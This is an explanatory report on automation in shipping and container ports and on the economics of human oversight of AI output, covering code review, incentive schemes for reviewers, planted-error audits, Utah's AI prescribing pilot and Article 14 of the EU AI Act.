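Shipowners disagree about how far to automate their ships. In 2018 Søren Skou, then chief executive of the container line Maersk, told Bloomberg that he did not expect regulators to allow huge container ships to sail without people, and did not think removing crews would make shipping much more efficient in his time. Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, writes that the industry has since moved away from fully uncrewed ships towards supervised ones. Kei is an executive at ABS, which certifies ships and is a partner in the Polaris study.

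Companies that favour shore control also point to a shortage of officers. SINTEF cites a 2021 forecast by BIMCO and another shipowners' group that the industry would be about 89,000 officers short by 2026. The shortage is partly due to pay, as it is with mine drivers.

Seafarers' organisations have tried more to shape the code than to stop it. The ITF, a transport workers' federation, and the international federation of shipmasters joined several governments in a draft submission, Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), which proposed new text for the chapter on crews and operators. At the meeting that adopted the code, one delegation said there was too little experience to decide whether a control centre could count as part of a ship's bridge.

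The Cook Islands asked how IMO would ensure a fair transition to other work for the many seafarers who could lose their jobs, particularly those from developing countries. A shortage of officers does not solve this problem, because many of the seafarers at risk are ratings, who would need years of training to become officers. If shore control succeeds, owners will also need fewer officers.

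## Container ports: crane drivers and the workers who secure containers

When a container ship reaches port, dockworkers called lashers unfasten the containers on deck, crane drivers lift them ashore, and other workers or machines carry them to a storage yard to wait for a truck, a train or another ship. Some ports have automated most of the yard work, but people still do most of the work between the ship and the quay. On the US East and Gulf coasts, a union contract would keep some of them there regardless of what the machines cost.

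### From the ship to the truck

At the Maasvlakte II terminal in Rotterdam, the cranes that unload ships have no cabs, gCaptain reports. An operator in a control room lifts a container off the ship and puts it on a battery-powered driverless vehicle. The vehicle leaves the container on a rack in the yard instead of waiting for the next crane. An automatic stacking crane on rails then collects the container and stores it.

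When a truck arrives, cameras and radio tags at the gate can identify it, and a clerk checks the details. The stacking crane brings the container to the truck, but at some terminals a remote operator guides it for the last few inches, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Port Infrastructure* (2024).

The intergovernmental International Transport Forum's *Container Port Automation* found that only 53 terminals, with about 4% of the world's capacity, had automated some of their work by 2021. Most of those terminals had automated only the yard, and none had completely automated its quay cranes, according to a summary by the shipping magazine HANSA (2021). The forum concluded that no fully automated terminal existed. CBS News uses a looser definition and counts three fully automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach, where machines stack the containers and carry them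 from the quay.

### How lashers secure containers

Below deck, steel guides hold the containers in place. On deck, a twistlock at each corner fastens a container to the one beneath it. Lashers also brace the lower containers with steel rods, which they hook into the corners and tighten with a screw. Before unloading, they take off the rods and release the locks. The locks usually come ashore still attached to the containers' bottom corners, so other workers have to remove them before the containers go into the yard. When a ship is loading, these workers fit locks to the containers.

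Securing containers is heavy and dangerous work. A robotics executive interviewed in MIRMI's *Automating Terminal Operations* describes people walking under containers with a lock for each of the four corners. The equipment maker Kalmar said in 2017 that two people per container did this job, beneath suspended loads and in the path of vehicles. Lashers on deck can also fall, or drop a rod on a colleague. ICHCA International's *AutoLash Corner Casting and Ship-to-Shore Spreader* (2026) says that shipping lines want ever larger ships unloaded faster, while terminals are under pressure to make the quay safer. All three descriptions come from publicity for technology meant to replace this manual work, but nobody disputes that standing under a hanging container is dangerous.

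### Why people still handle the locks

Machines that remove and insert twistlocks on the quay have existed for years. MarineLink (2012) reported that the engineering group Cargotec had added one to its products that year. The crane lowers the container onto a platform, which takes the locks out or puts them in. Kalmar, a Cargotec brand, said that one operator could look after three or four platforms and deal with the exceptions. Other designs use robot arms, drive-through stations or mobile robots. Fraunhofer CML's *SIM-TWIST* (2025), a presentation by a German research centre, lists systems connected with the ports of Qingdao and Tianjin and the terminal companies PSA Singapore and DP World.

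Cost is therefore a plausible reason why most terminals still do this by hand. By Kalmar's figures, one operator could replace eight people working under four cranes. For every hour the four cranes work, the terminal would save $490 if each person costs $70 an hour, but only $70 if each costs $10, which may not pay for the machines. The saving is uncertain even where wages are high. Fraunhofer CML and the operator of a terminal in Wilhelmshaven, Germany, are still running simulations of how the machines would affect productivity and how much they would save.

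Stopping at a platform may slow the crane. If the stop adds ten seconds to a two-minute cycle, the crane moves nearly 8% fewer containers an hour. A ship may be in port for only a day or two, so its owner will notice the delay. Some cranes avoid it by using two hoists, one to bring the container to a platform on the crane and another to lower it to the quay, but these cranes are more expensive.

The job is also harder because ships bring their own twistlocks, of many designs and in varying condition, and a terminal's machine has to handle all of them.

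Divided ownership also discourages investment. The shipping line owns the locks, the terminal owns the cranes, and the container may belong to a third company. A line that buys self-releasing locks saves the terminal more labour than it saves itself. AutoLash, the system that ICHCA International describes, would eliminate twistlocks by changing both the corners of the container and the frame the crane uses to grip it. The first line to fit the new corners would gain little until ports bought the matching frames, and buying them would bring ports little benefit until many containers had the corners. Each firm might find the change too expensive even if it would save the industry money overall.

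None of the types of machine that Fraunhofer CML lists handles the rods on deck. A robot would have to move along narrow walkways that differ from ship to ship, lift long rods into place and tighten them correctly. If twistlock machines were free, terminals would probably need far fewer people on the quay, but they would still need lashers on the ship.

### From the cab to a desk

The driver of a ship-to-shore crane traditionally sits in a cab high above the quay and looks down through the floor at the container. Remote operation replaces that view with camera images. Holmgren's *Remotely controlled quay cranes* reports that the first step at Manzanillo International Terminal in Panama was a fixed cabin on the leg of the crane, where drivers could use the cameras in a familiar setting. At Busan in South Korea, operators watch from several angles and have diagrams of the loading sequence,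 according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Remotely Operated Crane, Busan Container Terminal (BCT)*.

Moving the driver to an office doesn't reduce the number of drivers. The crane maker ABB says that each ship-to-shore crane usually has its own operator because so many steps need manual control, whereas one person can supervise about 25 automatic stacking cranes. A stacking crane runs on fixed rails above a yard where software knows the position of every container, while a ship moves with the water and wind, and its deck looks different on every visit.

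ABB is trying to close this gap with a system that automates work over the ship. Maritime Professional's *ABB Introduces Quay Crane Automation Solution* (2026) reported its launch in May 2026. ABB says the system will let one operator supervise several quay cranes, but its announcement gives no performance figures. Most of these jobs survive for now because machines can't do the work as well as drivers. If ABB's system can, cost will better explain why the remaining drivers still have jobs.

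Remote operation also means that operators no longer have to climb the crane or spend hours in a vibrating cab, and they can take breaks more easily. But rain or fog can block a camera when a driver in the cab could still see. One terminal told GAO that it had tried remote control of its yard cranes and gone back to cabs because the work was slower and the operators liked it less.

### Does automation pay?

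The International Transport Forum found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. A port's size, location and organisation mattered more. Automation reduced labour costs but increased capital costs, so whether it saved money depended on local wages and how many workers it replaced.

A survey by the consultants McKinsey, quoted by King (2019), found that operating costs at automated ports fell by 15% to 35%, but productivity also fell, by 7% to 15%. One port executive told McKinsey that quay cranes made a little over 20 moves an hour at fully automated terminals and nearly 40 at many conventional ones. That gap is much wider than the survey's figures, so it probably describes some of the worst cases. A gap that wide would matter a lot to a shipping line, because five cranes would need about 27 hours to move 3,000 containers at 22 moves an hour, but only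 about 16 hours at 37.

A later survey by PortEconomics was more favourable. It identified 62 terminals with some automation in 2021, and managers at the 32 that responded said they had achieved most of the benefits they expected, including lower labour costs. But these managers were judging their own companies' investments, and almost half the terminals didn't respond. The results are also consistent with McKinsey's findings, since a terminal can spend less on labour and still work more slowly.

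GAO looked for better evidence in 2023 but didn't find enough to draw broad conclusions, so it relied mainly on interviews with 34 ports, companies, unions and other organisations. Two terminal operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. Another operator, which had spent ten years rebuilding its terminal, called it the most productive in the United States, with twice its former capacity. The terminal's labour costs had risen, partly because it was handling more cargo, and its machines broke down more often than conventional ones.

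Evidence that automation makes ports safer is also limited. One operator told GAO that it had two or three injuries a month before it introduced automatic cranes and none in the months since. The International Transport Forum accepted that taking people out of dangerous places was beneficial, but found little solid data showing that ports had become much safer overall.

### Why large ports with high wages automate first

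Several American ports and operators told GAO that automated cargo equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself. By then it would be near the end of its working life, with little or no time left to earn a profit.

Automation pays for itself sooner at terminals that handle more containers. One person interviewed by GAO estimated that a terminal needed at least 2.5 to 3 million TEU a year to justify the cost (a twenty-foot container counts as one TEU and a forty-foot container as two). Most American container ports handle less than that.

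Wages matter just as much. An experienced dockworker on the US East Coast costs at least $73 an hour in basic pay and benefit contributions under the *Master Contract* between the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), an employers' group, and the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA). If automation adds $50 million a year to a terminal's fixed costs and saves half an hour of paid work per container, it breaks even at about 1.4 million containers a year when labour costs $73 an hour. At $10 an hour, it needs 10 million.

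Volume also has to be steady, because idle cranes cost money, just as Amazon's robots would if they sat idle outside the holiday season. The International Transport Forum therefore thought automation less suitable for ports that mainly transfer containers between ships, because their traffic is volatile. People GAO interviewed thought such ports more suitable, because the work is simpler without trucks or trains. Both views could be right. Singapore handles many of these transfers and told GAO they were a key reason to automate, but it may be large enough to absorb the swings in traffic.

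Some terminals automate to save space. Automatic cranes can stack containers more densely, and GAO describes an operator that chose them partly because its new site was small and narrow. The operator also said it might not have automated without undeveloped land to build on, since converting a working terminal costs more and can interrupt business. Worldwide, a shortage of land has been a fairly minor motive, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation*.

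Cost is a good explanation for why people still drive yard cranes and yard vehicles at small or low-wage ports, and why they still drive trucks at small mines.

### The American dock contract

In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days. They went back to work after employers agreed to raise the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 over six years, but the two sides still had to settle the rules on automation (Fortune, 2025). Members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) approved the full contract in February 2025, with nearly 99% in favour (ILA, *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports*, 2025). The contract covers about 35 ports and runs until 30 September 2030.

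| Technology | Rule under the contract |
|---|---|
| Terminals and cargo equipment "devoid of human interaction" | Barred |
| Remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes | Barred |
| Automation or AI that does clerks' work | Barred |
| New remotely operated yard cranes | Allowed, with at least one operator per crane while the terminal serves ships and trucks at once |
| Other new technology | Allowed once the two sides agree on staffing, or after arbitration |

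The first ban is weaker than it sounds because, read literally, it doesn't apply to a terminal where people handle the exceptions. The International Transport Forum found no terminal that worked without people.

The staffing rule for yard cranes has a larger effect. ABB estimates that one person could supervise 25 highly automated cranes, but the contract requires 25 people when the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. The other 24 cost at least $1,752 an hour, and they would keep their jobs even if the cranes and software were free. When the cranes are serving only ships, local negotiators decide the number. Cranes already in use keep their current staffing.

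An employer that wants other technology must notify the union before buying it. Local negotiators have 120 days to agree. A joint committee then has 30 days to settle any remaining issues, and an arbitrator decides anything still in dispute. The union can't block every new machine, but it can make sure staffing is part of the decision. It can also demand an audit, and an employer caught breaking the rules pays $10,000 a day.

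During the negotiations, the ILA told its members that it welcomed technology "only when a human being remains at the helm" and that even partial automation replaced jobs. Employers argued that American ports were falling behind more automated ones such as Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore, according to Fortune.

A study for the West Coast dockworkers' union, cited by SupplyChainBrain, estimated that automation at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs. But the Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* notes that growth or decline in trade may affect jobs more than automation does. The employers' comparison with foreign ports is weaker than it looks, because the busiest foreign ports also handle much more cargo, and the International Transport Forum didn't find that automation generally made ports more productive.

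The contract lets employers install new remote-controlled yard cranes but not remote-controlled quay cranes. The Maritime Executive reported that the union's president, Harold Daggett, said it gave "full protections against automation", which is an overstatement. Remote-controlled quay cranes would not have eliminated many drivers' jobs immediately, but once drivers work at desks, it is easier to have each of them operate a second crane.

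An Australian dispute shows why the exact wording of labour agreements matters. DP World wanted to move its quay crane drivers in Fremantle to an office, where they would use the same joysticks. No operators would lose their jobs, but their union argued that the change was automation and breached its agreement. In August 2026 a federal court ruled for the company, according to *A win for remote crane operation* (2026). The American contract avoids this dispute by banning remote quay cranes by name.

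### Who could stop a failure

Lashers can oversee what happens close to them. They can notice a cracked corner, a jammed lock or a crane that moves when it should be still. They handle the equipment every day and have a strong motive to pay attention, because a mistake could kill them. They can warn the crane driver by radio, but if a container falls, they only have time to run.

The workers who handle twistlocks on the quay also lack the information to catch errors in the loading plan. If a customer has understated a container's weight, software may put it too high in a stack, and the workers can still close every lock properly. The stack may not collapse until a storm a week later, when only the ship's crew is there. Replacing the quay workers would therefore remove little oversight of the wider system, and would take them out of a dangerous place. But the machine or someone else would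 have to check for damaged locks.

An operator with one quay crane can oversee it much better, because the operator controls every lift, stays in practice and can stop the crane at once. The main weakness is that a camera may miss something and the operator can't feel the crane shake.

An operator overseeing 25 stacking cranes, each making 20 moves an hour, has about seven seconds per container. Like the remote staff who help warehouse robots, the operator can therefore miss errors that the software doesn't report. For example, if a container is still locked to a truck's trailer, a crane can lift the truck along with it. An operator guiding that lift can see the wheels leave the ground and stop the crane, but one who is busy with another crane may not notice unless a sensor triggers an alarm. The contract's one-to-one rule therefore preserves some real oversight as well as jobs, at least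 when the operator is controlling the crane and not just sitting beside the controls.

The contract may protect oversight more directly at the gate. Clerks must check every container that enters or leaves against the appointment system, in real time and not from a recording. They can catch a container number that the cameras have misread before the container leaves the port. But one terminal told GAO that its clerks dealt with nearly 5,000 trucks a day. If almost every record is correct, clerks will find it hard to keep looking closely.

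## People who check the work of AI systems

A port clerk who checks truck records does one small part of the work of moving containers. When an AI system writes software or a prescription, checking it may be the only work left for a person. In that case, the employer no longer gets oversight free from someone hired for another task, and can save money by paying for less of it.

### How people review AI-written code

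Most software companies check new code before they use it. A developer submits a change, called a pull request, and automatic tests run on it. A colleague then reads the altered lines and asks for corrections or approves the change, which then becomes part of the product. If it causes trouble later, someone can revert (undo) it. AI agents now write many of these changes, and AI review tools also comment on them.

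He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed this shift at one medium-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double their output of changes within a year. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 changes between January 2024 and April 2026. In April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 changes, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them. AI may not account for the whole increase. When the researchers compared developers who had started using AI with other developers in the same months, they estimated a gain of roughly 50%.

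The company had 3.1 times as many changes to review as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of changes | Before the rise in AI use | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate how much code went unread, because the total was also growing. For every 100 changes in early 2025 there were about 310 in April 2026, so the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to 65, but only because there were more reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month while approving twice as many without commenting.

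Overload explains the decline better than blind trust in AI, since reviewers do not seem to have been especially careless with AI's work. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were about as likely to get a human review as the others. They also drew 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to final approval.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations' AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused most of it. The review rate for "fleet operators", who run many AI agents, fell below 30%.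 It was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI does not fully account for this group's low rate.

Review can also limit how much a company gains from AI. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 firms in which coding agents increased the amount of code written but not the amount of software released. A French account of what appears to be the same study, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, reports that reviews took 49% longer and that review requests nearly doubled. A company in this position has a financial reason to review less.

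### Why the revert rate says little about checking

The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise at the company He and colleagues studied. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it does not show that people were checking well.

Suppose an AI gets 5% of changes wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes. One change in 100 then goes into the product with a fault. If a better AI gets only 2% wrong and reviewers catch half of the mistakes, the result is still one in 100. The revert rate could therefore stay the same while reviewers became much worse at catching mistakes.

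A revert also requires someone to notice the fault. A customer will probably notice a broken button within hours, but a security hole may go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that parts of AI research were becoming automated but that people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This figure doesn't measure how much of the code people checked. Someone who tells an agent what to build has steered it, whether or not anyone reads the code afterwards, and the other 12% of changes may have had a careful review or none. The figure is more useful for explaining why the developers still have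 jobs. If most changes still need human help, the limits of what AI can do protect those jobs more than its price does.

### The contracting paradox

Reviewers need to be willing to check, as well as have enough time. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by the school's professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. As AI gets more reliable, motivating people to check it becomes more expensive.

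Suppose that checking an item costs the reviewer e in time and effort, and that the AI gets it wrong with probability p. The employer cannot see whether the reviewer really checked, so it pays a bonus B whenever the final result is correct. A reviewer who checks and fixes every error earns B − e. One who approves everything unread still earns the bonus whenever the AI was right, which is worth (1 − p)·B on average. Checking pays only if

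B − e ≥ (1 − p)·B, or B ≥ e/p

If checking an item costs $1, the bonus has to be at least $10 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and $1,000 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The employer pays this bonus on every correct item, including the many that the AI got right by itself.

| AI error rate | Bonus per correct item | Errors in 1,000 items | Total bonuses | Bonuses per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
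| 10% | $10 | 100 | $10,000 | $100 |
| 1% | $100 | 10 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

In each row, the reviewer's effort is worth only $1,000. With the most reliable AI, checking is worthwhile to society if the one error it catches would do more than $1,000 of damage. An employer using this bonus would pay for checking only if the damage exceeded $1 million. Work where an error would do between $1,000 and $1 million of damage therefore goes unchecked, even if the employer would bear all of the damage itself.

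According to Wharton, a rational firm may respond by delaying the better AI, by trusting it and accepting some failures, or by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The last option could easily let more errors through. If the less reliable AI is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer misses one error in 20, five errors per 1,000 items get through. The better AI, which is wrong 0.1% of the time, would let through one without a reviewer.

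*Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a related effect in finance. In its model, better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the employer has to pay more to make effort worthwhile.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The formula treats the bonus as the reviewer's only reason to check. Real reviewers may also check because they take pride in their work, fear losing their jobs or expect to maintain the code themselves. The decline in checking in He and colleagues' study does not test the paradox, because the developers were working towards a target for the number of changes and the paper describes no bonus for correct reviews.

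The simple calculation also assumes that a reviewer who looks will find every error. If the reviewer finds only half, the bonus has to double, to $2,000 at the lowest error rate. The calculation further assumes that checking always costs $1, but a clearer explanation from the AI or a better display could reduce that. Halving the cost of checking would halve the bonus.

A third assumption is that employers can reward but not punish. A $1,000 fine for each missed error would give the same incentive, and reviewers who checked properly would rarely have to pay it. Professional liability works a little like this for doctors. But few office workers would accept such a contract, and the employer would have to discover the error and prove who missed it.

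### Audits, planted errors and pay for errors found

Auditing a random sample reduces an employer's cost of finding out which results are correct, but not the average bonus paid per item. If the employer examines only 10% of items, the bonus for each correct one has to be ten times larger, because the reviewer has only a one-in-ten chance of earning it. At the lowest error rate, that bonus is $10,000, and the average payment per item is still $1,000.

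Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the problem extends beyond simple bonuses to any payment based only on how accurate the final results are, including random checks, agreement with other reviewers and bonuses for a whole batch. Under all of these schemes, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

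However, the growth can be much slower. For payments that add up item by item, the proof shows that pay must grow at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the error rate. This quantity becomes 100 times larger when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%. For more complicated rules and a reviewer who does not mind risk, the proof guarantees only that pay grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p, which triples over the same range.

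The size of the bonus needed to make checking worthwhile depends heavily on how the bonus is designed. Suppose a reviewer is paid only if all 1,000 items in a batch are correct. With an AI that is wrong 0.1% of the time, someone who checks nothing has a 37% chance of being paid. A bonus of about $1,580 for the whole batch is therefore enough to make checking worthwhile, while separate bonuses for each item would total $1 million. If the AI became ten times more reliable, the batch bonus would have to rise to about $10,500. The employer would also need to know whether every item was correct, which is difficult if the reviewer was hired to find that out.

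Yin and colleagues propose that the employer make the AI's answer wrong on a small, random share of items and pay the reviewer a bonus for correcting each of these planted errors. If 2% of items contain a planted error and each correction earns $50, checking an item earns the reviewer $1 on average, however rarely the AI makes mistakes of its own. Reviewing 1,000 items costs the employer $1,000 in bonuses, which is exactly what the effort is worth.

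The reviewer must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones. An employer can alter the AI's answers or reuse old, corrected mistakes. Altered answers are easy to produce in bulk but may look artificial, while old mistakes are realistic but limited in supply. If the planted errors are all spelling mistakes, reviewers will learn to look for spelling mistakes. Yin and colleagues developed the method mainly for data labeling, where a missed planted error is easy to remove afterwards. A hospital that planted a wrong dose would have to be certain of catching it before it reached a patient.

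Planted errors could also improve reviewers' attention, which the formula leaves out. Someone who meets one mistake in every 50 items has more reason to stay alert than someone who meets one in every 1,000. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch also directly measures how well they are checking, which neither the revert rate nor the DeepMind figure does.

Paying for each real error found would also work in principle. The reward at the lowest error rate would again be $1,000, but the employer would pay it about once per 1,000 items rather than for nearly every item. Yin and colleagues' proof does not rule this out, because the employer uses extra information about whether the AI's original answer was wrong. The employer only has to verify the errors that reviewers report.

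Income would be unpredictable, though. A reviewer who carefully checked 1,000 items would have a 37% chance of finding no faults and earning nothing, so most people would want a wage as well. Reviewers would have a reason to report trivial faults, and developers who review each other's code could agree to leave mistakes for one another to find.

An employer could also audit the checking instead of the result, for example by asking a reviewer to explain a randomly chosen change. This rewards effort even when the AI made no mistake, but it takes another expert's time.

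Wharton recommends AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others. If an AI were wrong on 0.1% of items, and all those errors fell within a recognisable 1%, the error rate in that group would be 10%. The employer could pay $10 bonuses on ten items in every 1,000, totalling $100, and leave the rest alone. This works only if the reviewer knows where to expect errors, and warehouse robots made many of their mistakes on attempts they had not flagged as difficult.

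### Skipping checks on an unreliable AI

The paradox concerns AI that is nearly always right, but people may also have good reasons not to check AI that is often wrong. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or use the AI without checking. The worker chooses the option that is best for them, weighing the chance of success against the effort.

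In one of their examples, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI only 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer. If doing the task by hand takes 2.5 points of effort, a worker who lets the AI do it unchecked saves that effort and loses 1.4 points from extra failures, for an overall gain of 1.1. The employer loses 2.6 points from the same failures and gains only 0.75, because in the example only 30% of the effort saved counts as a gain to the employer.

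A worker who is good at spotting errors would check the AI's result, but one who is bad at it would not, because checking would achieve too little. Huang and colleagues find that a small difference in this skill can switch a worker from one way of working to another. An employer that gives everyone the same AI may therefore get better results from some people and worse results from others, even if nobody is lazy or overconfident. Training people to find errors would help more than telling them to be careful.

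### Will there be enough people to check?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that human checking is unstable. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep reducing the cost of automating tasks, but the cost of checking falls much less because it depends on human time and experience. AI can therefore do a growing amount of work that nobody can afford to verify.

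Suppose an AI writes an engineering report for $100 and an expert spends an hour checking it for another $100. If the AI's price falls to $1, checking makes up 99% of the cost, and a competitor that skips it can sell the report for almost nothing. The careful firm will lose business if customers cannot tell the two reports apart. When an unchecked report is wrong, other people will bear much of the damage, which Catalini and colleagues call a "Trojan Horse" externality. The same problem arises when a mine or warehouse owner counts only part of the damage from an accident.

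Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. People usually become experts by doing routine work as juniors, so a firm that gives the routine work to AI stops training the people who would later check the AI's work. The experts who remain help to replace themselves by recording their knowledge in a form that companies can use to train AI. Catalini and colleagues call these two processes the "Missing Junior Loop" and the "Codifier's Curse".

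The argument is plausible, but it comes from an economic model, and its weakest part is the claim that checking stays expensive. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A person can quickly see whether a completed sudoku is right, and a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable language. Catalini and colleagues themselves point out that the first popular uses of AI were ones where people could judge the result in seconds. Checking is harder for work such as a long-term investment plan, where a bad result may not be obvious for years. Software falls in between, because automatic tests are quick to run but cover only the faults that someone thought to test for.

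Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on discussions with ten of the lab's researchers and engineers, describes validation as a new bottleneck in science. An AI can propose a thousand hypotheses in the time a laboratory needs to test one.

Junior training doesn't have to disappear either. Airlines use simulators to train pilots for emergencies that rarely happen, and Catalini and colleagues suggest that AI could create realistic practice for other professions. A software firm could have juniors write some code by hand or search for planted errors. But the firm pays for this training and a rival may then hire the people it trained, so each firm would prefer the others to do it.

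### AI that checks AI

The most obvious objection to Catalini and colleagues is that AI can do the checking too. An AI reviewer does not get bored or need financial incentives, and it gets cheaper as the AI that does the work gets cheaper. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI already reviewed more changes than people did, and some changes were approved automatically.

Catalini and colleagues reply that this creates false confidence, because two AI systems may have the same blind spots. Suppose an AI makes errors in 1% of its work and an AI reviewer misses one error in ten. That leaves one error per 1,000 items. A second reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce this to one in 10,000 if its misses were unrelated to the first one's. If it missed exactly the same errors, the rate would stay at one in 1,000, although the company could say that two reviewers had approved the work.

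A company can measure how closely the misses overlap by giving both reviewers the same planted errors and counting how many neither finds. Using models from different developers may reduce the overlap, but models that learned from similar text could still make similar mistakes. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate AI code reviewers.

Adding a human reviewer does not guarantee an independent check. A reviewer who sees the AI's approval before reading the code may look less carefully, for the reasons psychologists give for over-reliance on machines in general. A company could hide the AI's verdict until the reviewer had reached their own, but the AI would then save the reviewer less time.

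Employers keep human reviewers because they do not trust AI to catch everything, because someone has to answer for the result, or because a rule requires it. AI review is already in use and costs far less than an hour of a developer's time, so cost is a reason to remove the person, as it is with the second airline pilot.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot that allows an AI from the company Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a doctor's role shrinks in three stages:

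| Patients | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it is issued |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

This takes the system from step five to roughly step seven on Sheridan's scale. The doctor can prevent a mistake in the first stage but can only correct it in the second. This is less worrying than in an aircraft, because people use acne creams for weeks and a doctor who finds the wrong one can tell the patient to stop.

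The first two stages would probably reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 100, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients, but less than a 1% chance of seeing none in the first 500. If the rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in the first 500 would be 61%. These figures assume that the doctor recognises every mistake, but a doctor who has approved 80 sensible prescriptions in a row may not read the next one very closely.

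Checking a sample of prescriptions can protect future patients but does little for most of those whose prescriptions contain a mistake. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, one of them wrong, and the doctor examines 20. The doctor would find a mistake about every ten weeks, and about ten patients would have received a wrong prescription by then. But if a software update suddenly made 20% of prescriptions wrong, that week's sample would have a 99% chance of including at least one. A weekly sample is therefore a reasonable safeguard against a breakdown of the system, provided the doctor or the state can quickly suspend it.

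The doctor reviews the AI's prescriptions because Utah required it for the pilot. Cost helps explain why the share reviewed shrinks. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour and each review takes two minutes, reviewing every prescription adds $5 to the cost of each, while reviewing one in ten adds an average of 50 cents. The state could learn more from the same money by including some invented patients for whom the AI's choice was deliberately wrong. It would then know what share of these mistakes the doctor catches, not just how many mistakes the doctor reports.

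### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written human oversight into law for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts. Those responsible for oversight must be able to:

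- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on machines
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. If two checkers each miss 10% of false matches, together they would miss 1%, but only if neither relaxes because the other is also looking.

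Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys. Most coding assistants are not high-risk systems, so the article would not cover the code reviewers that He and colleagues studied.

The list deals well with information and authority, two of the five conditions for oversight. Article 26 covers skill by requiring organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time, but the law sets no minimum time per decision or maximum number of decisions per person. It also does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

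The checkers' motive gets the least attention. Warning people that they may trust a machine too much does not give them a reason to check its work. A bank could comply with the design rules, install a stop button and train its staff, but still pay them by how many loan applications they process in an hour.

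## What cheaper AI does to the cost barrier

AI is getting cheaper very quickly, but it is only part of the cost of replacing a worker. An AI that reviews code needs little besides software and computing, while one that drives a truck also needs the truck, a radio network and permission to operate. The same fall in AI prices could therefore remove one job within a few years and barely affect another.

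### How fast AI prices are falling

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% every quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could correctly answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

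The cost of matching a new top score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year, and slows to less than five-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge extra for it.

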